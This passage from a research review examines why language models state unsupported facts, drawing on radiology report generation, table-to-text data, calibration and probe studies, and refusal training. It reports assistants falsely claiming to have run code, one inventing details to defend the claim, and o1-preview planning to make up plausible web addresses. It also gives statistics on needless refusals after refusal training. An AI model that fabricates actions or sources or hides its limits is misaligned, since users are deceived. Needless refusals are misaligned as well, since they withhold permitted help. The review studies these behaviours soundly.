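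They trained some versions of the model with these inputs and others without, then withheld the inputs from all of them at test time. The table shows how often each version mentioned information it had not been given.

| Inputs withheld at test time | What the report mentions | Trained without the inputs | Trained with the inputs | Radiologists' reports on the same patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
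| Earlier scan and report, Comparison section | A comparison over time | 75.8% | 38.6% | 91.8% |
| Side view, Technique section | The side view | 36.1% | 5.1% | 35.6% |

This experiment is close to decisive because both versions learned from the same reports and took the same test, differing only in whether the model could see what the radiologist had seen. The model trained without the hint mentioned comparisons about 75% of the time, almost exactly the rate in the whole dataset. It mentioned the side view about as often as radiologists did. Both results match the averaging prediction.

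A model trained with the inputs can learn to mention an earlier scan mainly when it has one, because its training includes examples with and without earlier scans and the prompt marks a missing section as "N/A". Learning this, rather than never to mention earlier scans, keeps the model useful for patients who have them.

Yet when the model had nothing to compare, it mentioned comparisons in 38.6% of its reports. One likely reason is that the training data still contained some unsupported comparisons. Only 64% of the MIMIC-CXR training examples came with an earlier scan, while about 75% of reports in the dataset mention a comparison. So in at least a tenth of the examples, the report probably compared the X-ray with something the model had not received.

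Partial information made false comparisons more likely. When Bannur and colleagues withheld only the earlier scan and its report and left the Comparison section in the prompt, the same model mentioned comparisons in 72.9% of its reports. The section showed that an earlier scan existed but didn't describe its findings. Bannur and colleagues suggest that whether the model describes a change depends on the Comparison section, and that it needs the earlier image to describe the change correctly.

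Every patient in the comparison test had an earlier scan, so the model was often right to imply that one existed, but it had no basis for saying how the patient had changed. A language model did the counting, and in a check it agreed with human labels on 96–98% of the reports.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, ran a similar test on MedGemma-4B, a medical model with 4 billion parameters. They trained one copy on single X-rays and another with added context, which included further views, earlier studies and the doctor's reason for ordering the scan. They then tested both without this context. In the findings section, which describes the image, comparison words appeared in 22.9% of reports from the copy trained on single X-rays and 10.7% of reports from the copy trained with context. In the impression section,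 which summarises the diagnosis, the shares were 43.8% and 25.8%. These counts include words such as "new" and "increased", which do not always imply an earlier scan.

The second copy was hardly better at interpreting the X-rays. On the main test set without context, its accuracy score rose from 40.2 to 40.6 for findings and fell from 52.7 to 51.6 for impressions. Training with the missing material can therefore reduce false claims of access without improving the model's other medical statements, and a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed most of the benefit.

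### Where radiology stands in 2026

Many recent systems take the earlier scan as an input. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) describes a prompt that includes the reason for the scan, the earlier scan and the earlier report only if they exist. In *CPVB-RG* (2026), three radiologists checked 135 reports from another system that uses earlier scans. They judged 60.7% completely correct and a further 28.9% correct apart from minor omissions. These grades cover whole reports, so they do not show how often the system invents a comparison.

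According to *Spatio-Temporal and Clinical Conditioning for Fine-Grained Radiology Report Retrieval* (2026), systems that assemble radiology reports from existing sentences still often choose ones about earlier scans when the patient has none.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, also treat false comparisons as frequent. They object to deleting comparisons from the training data because a model trained that way cannot describe real changes when it receives an earlier scan. The objection is fair, but it does not apply to systems trained with the earlier scan as an input.

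Their own method leaves the model's parameters alone and intervenes while it writes.

1. They collect pairs of reports on the same image, one with historical comparisons and one without.
2. They record the model's internal activations for both reports and subtract one set from the other.
3. They combine the differences into a single direction that is meant to represent historical language and exclude medical content.
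4. During writing, they shift the model's activations along this direction to make comparisons less likely.

On MIMIC-CXR, a classifier's score for historical language fell from 0.237 to 0.189, while an F1 score for medical findings rose from 0.224 to 0.321. Historical language therefore seems partly separable from what the model detected in the image, as it would be if the model had copied a habit of phrasing. But the historical-language score fell by only a fifth, and a second model with a different design was harder to steer.

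A model given the earlier scan can still invent other findings. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), written by the system's developer, describes a case in which several models received both a current and an earlier X-ray. Harrison.Rad 1.5 and GPT-5.4 described the changes correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 missed a large effusion and described catheters that were not there. A single case in a competitor's report is weak evidence of how often this happens. For subtle changes, the developer's product interprets each scan separately and then compares the results, so any change it reports must come from a difference between the two readings.

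### Tables, news and conversations

Researchers encountered the same problem in other kinds of text before language models became widely used assistants. In table-to-text generation, a model writes a description from a table of facts. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019) reported that 62% of the human-written descriptions in WikiBio, a dataset of short biographies, contained information missing from the table.

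The usual evaluation scores added to the problem by comparing a model's output only with the human description, so a model lost points for leaving out facts it could not have known. The paper proposed a score that also checks the output against the table. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (2017) had already criticized BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap, for mainly rewarding fluent text. One of that paper's two collections of basketball reports came from fans, who often wrote about things other than the statistics in the table. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) found that very few researchers had tried to keep models faithful to the other collection's tables.

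For ToTTo, a table-to-text dataset from 2020, annotators edited Wikipedia sentences until selected table cells supported them. Models trained on the edited sentences still sometimes added unsupported phrases.

News summaries had a similar gap. In a widely used dataset of BBC articles, the summary is the article's opening sentence, and the model sees only the rest. The journalist could put a name or a figure in the opening sentence and never repeat it. Maynez and colleagues (2020) had people check summaries against the text the model had seen, and found unsupported information in more than 70% of the models' summaries and about three quarters of the journalists'.

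Dziri and colleagues (2022) studied conversations in which one speaker is supposed to rely on a given document, and separated the faults in the data from those the model adds. More than 60% of the human responses in standard datasets included claims that the document did not support, and models trained on these responses made such claims even more often. A model that reproduced the average behavior of the human responses would make unsupported claims at the same rate, so averaging does not explain the increase. Part of the increase may come from how models choose words. If most training responses add something unsupported, a model that always picks the most probable continuation may do so nearly every time.

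### Assistants that claim to have run code

Some deployed assistants claim to have done things they could not have done. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. The model had no tool for running code, but it repeatedly said that it had run some. In one conversation it said it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users questioned its results, it often invented more details to defend its story.

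Training on text by better-informed authors could lead a model to claim knowledge it lacks. A programmer who writes "I ran this and got 17" has usually run the program, but a model trained on that sentence learns to write it without having run anything. A model trained to use a code tool may also keep writing as if it had the tool when the tool is missing.

But Transluce proposed several other causes that predict the same behaviour. The model might be going along with a user who assumes that it can run code. Reinforcement learning might have rewarded correct final answers regardless of what the model said about how it got them. Another proposed cause is specific to OpenAI's reasoning models, whose private reasoning is discarded between turns. When a user asks how the model obtained an earlier number, it no longer has access to the reasoning that produced it, and may invent a plausible account.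 Changing the human-written training text would not restore that reasoning.

Halstead and Westover describe similar behaviour in o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. They asked it for the result of a program and insisted that it carry out every step exactly as written. The model sometimes claims to have completed such tasks when it can't do them, and they report that its reasoning often shows that the deception is intentional. They suggest that OpenAI's deliberative alignment could be responsible, and offer alternative hypotheses and experiments to distinguish them.

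The hint in deliberative alignment is a set of safety rules, which do not contain the results of users' programs. The model therefore could not have learned to state such results by imitating a teacher that had seen them. If deliberative alignment does cause these false claims, it probably does so in another way, such as through the reinforcement learning that follows fine-tuning.

Invented sources raise the same difficulty. Futurism's *Scheming AI* quotes the reasoning of o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, as it prepared a list of references. The model wrote that it could not retrieve web addresses and "so should format plausible ones". If it had only learned the style of authors with real sources, it would have had no need to mention that it lacked access. Its plan to hide that limitation looks more like an attempt to satisfy the request.

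Some evaluations directly measure whether models make claims about material they weren't given. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a test that removed the images from a set of questions about charts. The older o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI had given GPT-5 impossible tasks during training and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The result shows that a newer model can largely avoid the fault, but the two models differ in many ways, and rewards for honesty could suppress the habit whatever caused it.

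The radiology studies are better evidence about causes because researchers retrained models after editing the reports or supplying the missing scans. The assistant studies tested finished models whose training data and rewards are not public. Each proposed cause would need its own experiment to distinguish it from the others.

| Possible cause of a false claim to have run code | Experiment |
|---|---|
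| Training text by authors who had run the code | Remove claims about running code from the text and retrain |
| Rewards for confident or correct-looking answers | Keep the text, penalise false claims about actions and retrain |
| A tool that was present in training and missing in use | Restore the tool, or state clearly in the prompt that it is missing |
| Discarded reasoning | Keep the earlier reasoning in view and ask the same follow-up question |
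| Role-play or agreement with the user | Ask neutrally, without implying that the model can run code |

Outside researchers can try the third and fifth experiments on a deployed assistant. The fourth requires access to the assistant's reasoning, which companies often hide. If a model's training data is private, only its developer can run the first two.

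## Calibration research: does the model register that it does not know?

So far, we have said that a model feigns knowledge when it gives 1962 as the birth year of a woman it knows nothing about, regardless of its internal state. In everyday speech, though, a person feigns knowledge only if they are at least somewhat aware that they lack it. If the model's internal state is the same when it invents a year as when it remembers one, "mistaken" is the better word. "Feigns" is closer if the state differs and the model's wording hides the difference, although a difference that researchers can detect may not affect what the model writes.

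Whether a model registers that it does not know also affects how to correct it. If it has no internal sign of its ignorance, it needs outside help, such as a search tool, but if it has a sign and doesn't express it, it may only need different training.

### Three places to look for confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it answers 100 questions about birth years. On 50 of them it gives its answer a probability of 80% and gets 40 right, and on the other 50 it gives 30% and gets 15 right. Its token probabilities are perfectly calibrated. But if it also adds "I'm 95% sure" to every answer, its stated confidence is 40 points too high, because only 55 of the 100 are right.

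A third source of evidence is the model's internal activations. Researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the model knows the answer. They usually score it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen known case above a randomly chosen unknown one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A model can be calibrated without being able to tell what it knows from what it doesn't. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts the average annual chance of rain every day. The forecasts are calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The paper also reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement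 learning.

The three measures often disagree. *HaluNet* (2025), a method for detecting false answers, combines several internal signals because a model can assign a high probability to an answer with no factual support. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) compares detection methods by where they measure uncertainty. Methods that rely on the model's wording were the worst at catching confabulated answers, which contain no verbal sign of doubt. Of the uncertainty-based methods, those that use internal states performed best.

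### Signs of ignorance inside the model

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that language models could largely predict whether they knew the answer to a question. Later work has studied where this ability comes from and when it fails.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on biographies of invented people, then tested them on 16,000 others not in the training data. Early in training, the models had learned only how common each birthplace or university was, and their predictions for everyone matched those frequencies, as the averaging result predicts. Once the models began to learn facts about particular people, they also became overconfident about people they had not seen, and their predictions for those people became worse than simply using the frequencies.

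The models were still less confident, on average, about strangers than about people they had learned about, so their probabilities carried some sign of ignorance. That average difference doesn't mean that one could pick out each invented fact. The result also shows that real models can be worse calibrated than the averaging result implies, even before fine-tuning.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a more specific signal. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features, to look for features that respond only to known names or only to unknown ones. One feature was active for LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine",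 and another for Wilson Brown, a made-up player, and "Turquoise Submarine".

These features affect whether the model answers. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, the model invented details about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. Removing the unknown-name feature made the model refuse much less often. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

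The autoencoder had been trained on the base model, so the signal existed before anyone taught the model to decline questions. Chat training apparently connected it to refusals. In 2025, Anthropic traced computations inside its own model and found similar evidence in "known answer" features, which lead to invented facts when they misfire.

A model can have a nearly perfect internal signal that a name is unfamiliar and still almost never admit ignorance. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented names. Before the models began to answer, probes separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Yet in 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of whom were obscure or invented, the models declined twice and hedged once.

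However, a model can recognise a name without knowing facts about the person. Under strict grading, the smallest model answered reliably about none of the 42 famous athletes and the largest about 19, though both recognised the names. Brzezinka's measurements were also much worse at separating right from wrong answers about famous athletes. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) offers the explanation that a wrong answer based on a real association with the subject involves much the same internal process as a right one. A model that wrongly says a famous footballer won a trophy may have no internal sign of the error.

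Some errors don't come from missing knowledge. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two similar scientists matched a description. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, and many errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the deciding facts.

### Why the signal does not stop the answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters choose between answering and declining. Just before the first word of each response, they compared the model's scores for the most likely word to begin an answer and the most likely word to begin a refusal. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, and on 41% for the worst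 model.

The researchers traced the choice between answering and declining to a small set of components, typically about 5% of those in the model. The components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour declining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. This explains how a model can contain a signal that it does not know the answer and still give one. But some of the questions were ones nobody can answer, and others lacked a necessary document, so part of the signal may concern the question instead of the model's knowledge.

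In other tasks the signal arrives later still. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) covers models that call software tools and sometimes fill in a parameter that nothing in the request supports. A detector reading the model's internal states estimated the chance of an unsupported parameter at about 20% before the call and 16% once the model had chosen the tool. The estimate rose to 95% as soon as the model had written the unsupported parameter's name. A signal this late can prompt a correction, but it can't be the reason the model should have stopped before writing the name.

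### What fine-tuning does to the signal

Training on informed answers could erase the model's internal signal that it does not know, leaving it mistaken, or change only what it writes, which would be closer to feigning. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue for the second possibility in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a set of factual questions, after which it was much less likely to object to questions with false premises. Probes could still separate these questions from ordinary ones. Even probes trained on the original model worked on the fine-tuned one, so fine-tuning had barely changed how the model represented the difference.

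Their other argument is weaker. The model's honesty score recovered after only 60 steps of training on refusals, which they take as a sign that the awareness had been there all along. But a model can raise this score by refusing more questions of every kind. After refusal training, the score on false-premise questions rose from 56.5 to 68.6, while the gap between refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions narrowed from 23.3 to 20.9 percentage points.

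A false premise is also visible in the question, unlike a missing birth year, and Shi and colleagues did not choose training facts that the model lacked. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) did choose such facts in *MoRFI*, where they fine-tuned three models on sets in which the share of unknown facts ranged from zero to 100%. Accuracy fell as that share rose. In models trained only on unknown facts, adjusting a single internal feature restored many lost answers. A copy trained on known facts could also give between 72% and 87% of the recovered answers, so the training had blocked access to much of what the model knew without erasing it.

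That experiment tracked stored facts, not the model's internal signal that it lacks a fact. None of these studies measured the known-name and unknown-name features before and after training on facts chosen because the model lacked them. Doing so would take fairly few resources and would come closer than any existing experiment to settling whether hint-conditioned training makes models mistaken about what they know or makes them hide a lack of knowledge they still register.

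### Guessing without a hint

Models may also guess confidently for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning. Kalai and Vempala start from an old statistical estimate that the share of future observations that will be new is about equal to the share of past ones that occurred exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in a training corpus appear exactly once, about a fifth of the birthdays in fresh text will be new to the model, and a calibrated model must give roughly a fifth of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. It has no basis for distinguishing the true ones from the false. Since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, nearly all the unseen birthdays it produces will be false.

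The result assumes that the training text has no errors, that the facts are arbitrary (no rule could predict them), and that no unseen fact is far more likely than the rest. It doesn't apply to arithmetic, or to facts that appear many times, such as the titles of well-known articles. Something else must cause models to invent article titles.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

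error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with a real answer, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the minimum error rate is about 8% with a million examples and 18% with a hundred million. So the simple rule that a model will get a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth appear only once holds only for very large training sets.

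The bound applies to base models, which developers train to predict text. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a system that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would make no such errors, though it would predict ordinary text badly.

They argue that guessing survives later training because of how developers grade models. If wrong answers aren't penalized, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

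They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table shows the expected score from answering, compared with 0 for "I don't know". (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

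| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365, a random birthday | +0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

The argument about grading assumes that developers train or select models for their scores on such tests. It shows which behaviour the tests favour, but not how much of any particular model's guessing the tests caused.

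### How much is left for hints to explain

Pretraining and grading together would be expected to make a model state invented birthdays confidently, even without an informed teacher in fine-tuning. In the pilot study by Lin and colleagues, training on biographies written with retrieved documents instead of from memory added only about two false statements per biography, less than a tenth of the total.

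The two explanations overlap, though. Whoever wrote an obituary knew the person's birthday, and a model trained on it has to predict the date without that knowledge. In this sense, pretraining on human text is hint-conditioned training on a huge scale, and the Kalai results describe one of its consequences. They don't cover the effect of adding more informed answers after pretraining.

The best evidence for that effect comes from experiments that started from the same pretrained model and changed only the later training. Filtering out claims the model was unlikely to know cut unsupported claims in biographies by about a third. Radiology models mentioned comparisons with missing scans about half as often when their training had included the earlier scans. Grading can't explain either difference, since neither experiment rewarded correct answers. The Kalai results also don't predict that a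 model will cite a reference solution it never saw, because a guess doesn't need a made-up source to be rewarded as correct.

Many developers fine-tune models on informed answers and then apply reinforcement learning that gives no reward for "I don't know". To separate the effects of these two steps, an experimenter could train four copies of one model, covering every combination of fine-tuning data with or without hints and reinforcement learning with or without a penalty for wrong answers.

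### Training models to decline

R-Tuning, a method from 2023, sorts training questions by whether the model already knows the answer and trains it to express uncertainty about the ones it can't answer. The relabelling by Kang and colleagues works on the same principle. The main drawback is that the model may also decline questions it could have answered.

Shi and colleagues' results show how large that drawback can be. They gave their fine-tuned model this kind of refusal training and tested it on questions about real and non-existent concepts. They report the gap between its refusal rates on the two kinds of question and an F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are justified. If the test contains equal numbers of both kinds of question, these two figures determine the refusal rates in the last two columns.

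| Model | F1 | Gap in points | Refuses non-existent concepts | Refuses real concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 35.5 | 13.8 | 24% | 10% |
| After refusal training | 68.3 | 8.9 | 98% | 89% |
| After restoring selected neurons | 71.9 | 35.8 | 82% | 46% |

Refusal training nearly doubled the F1 score, but a model that refused every question would score almost as well, at 66.7. Accuracy on the factual questions also fell, from 30.7% to 27.1%. Shi and colleagues' own method, in the last row, restores a small number of neurons to their pre-fine-tuning values and then adjusts them. It discriminated much better and kept accuracy at 30.3%, but by this estimate it still refused nearly half the questions about real concepts. Becker and colleagues found a similar trade-off when a model trained on their filtered data refused half of its biographies.

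When Nguyen and colleagues moderately strengthened the components that favour declining, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but needless refusals rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. They did better by training a small classifier on the circuit's activations to decide when to decline. Needless refusals fell to 12.7%, and the share of correct decisions rose by 12.2 points to 81.4%. The classifier also improved results on two new datasets by an average of 6.9 points. This suggests that the models' activations contain more information about when to decline than the models use, though extracting it required labelled examples.

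A developer can reward a model for stating its confidence accurately instead of having it choose between answering and declining. Researchers applied this approach to reasoning models in 2025. One such reward gives 1 point for a correct answer, then subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a 40% chance of being right, a model that states 100% confidence averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points. A model that states 40% averages 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.16, the highest average possible for that answer. The model always answers, which avoids needless refusals, but the user has to decide what to do with an answer that is 40% likely to be right.

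*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) keeps the option of declining and weights each training example according to how well the model already knows the answer. On questions similar to the training data, the model was about as accurate as with ordinary fine-tuning, and it expressed uncertainty more often when it lacked the answer. Together with the neuron and classifier results, this suggests that needless refusals come partly from crude training methods and are not an unavoidable consequence of honesty.

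### Guessing, confabulating or lying

Researchers and commentators disagree about what to call answers that models give confidently without knowing. The writer Scott Alexander argued in 2026 for "shameless guesses" instead of "hallucinations". *Worth Reading* (2026), on the networking blog ipSpace.net, summarises his argument that training rewards right answers and doesn't penalise wrong ones, so the model behaves like a student who never leaves a blank. It adds that "hallucination" suits AI companies because nobody seems responsible for a hallucination.

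The comparison with a student who guesses fits reinforcement learning with no penalty for errors. It fits pretraining less well, because the pretraining loss penalises a model for giving probability to the wrong word. Students also usually know when they are guessing, and whether models know this is the point in dispute.

Others prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories that a patient reports without meaning to deceive. Brain activity can differ between true and false memories even when people are equally sure of both. Similarly, a model's activations can differ between known and unknown names while its answers sound the same. "Confabulation" does not imply that the speaker is aware of the difference, so it fits the evidence on internal signals better than "guess" or "lie". It fits less well in the case of o1-preview, which mentioned in its reasoning that it could not retrieve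 web addresses before it made some up.

A model trained to feign knowledge about one subject may also become less honest about others. In a 2026 experiment, researchers had Qwen 2.5 32B infer the sex of bloggers from their writing, and it was wrong 29% of the time. They trained one copy on its correct answers and reasoning and another on its wrong answers and reasoning, then asked both about unrelated subjects, including events that the Chinese government censors. The two copies changed in almost the same way, so training on falsehoods had not made the second copy more dishonest in general.

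The researchers also selected 34 persuasive wrong answers and used a probe to check whether the model's activations pointed to the right answer instead. They did in 74% of cases. Training on the wrong answers made the model slightly more likely to repeat the Chinese government's framing, but it did no worse on the MASK test of lying under pressure. The sample was small, and 74% accuracy on a two-way choice is weak evidence that the model believed the answers were wrong. Other experiments have found that the effects of narrow training on harmful behaviour can spread widely, so the result may not hold for every kind of falsehood. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn to state things it has no basis for without becoming generally deceptive.
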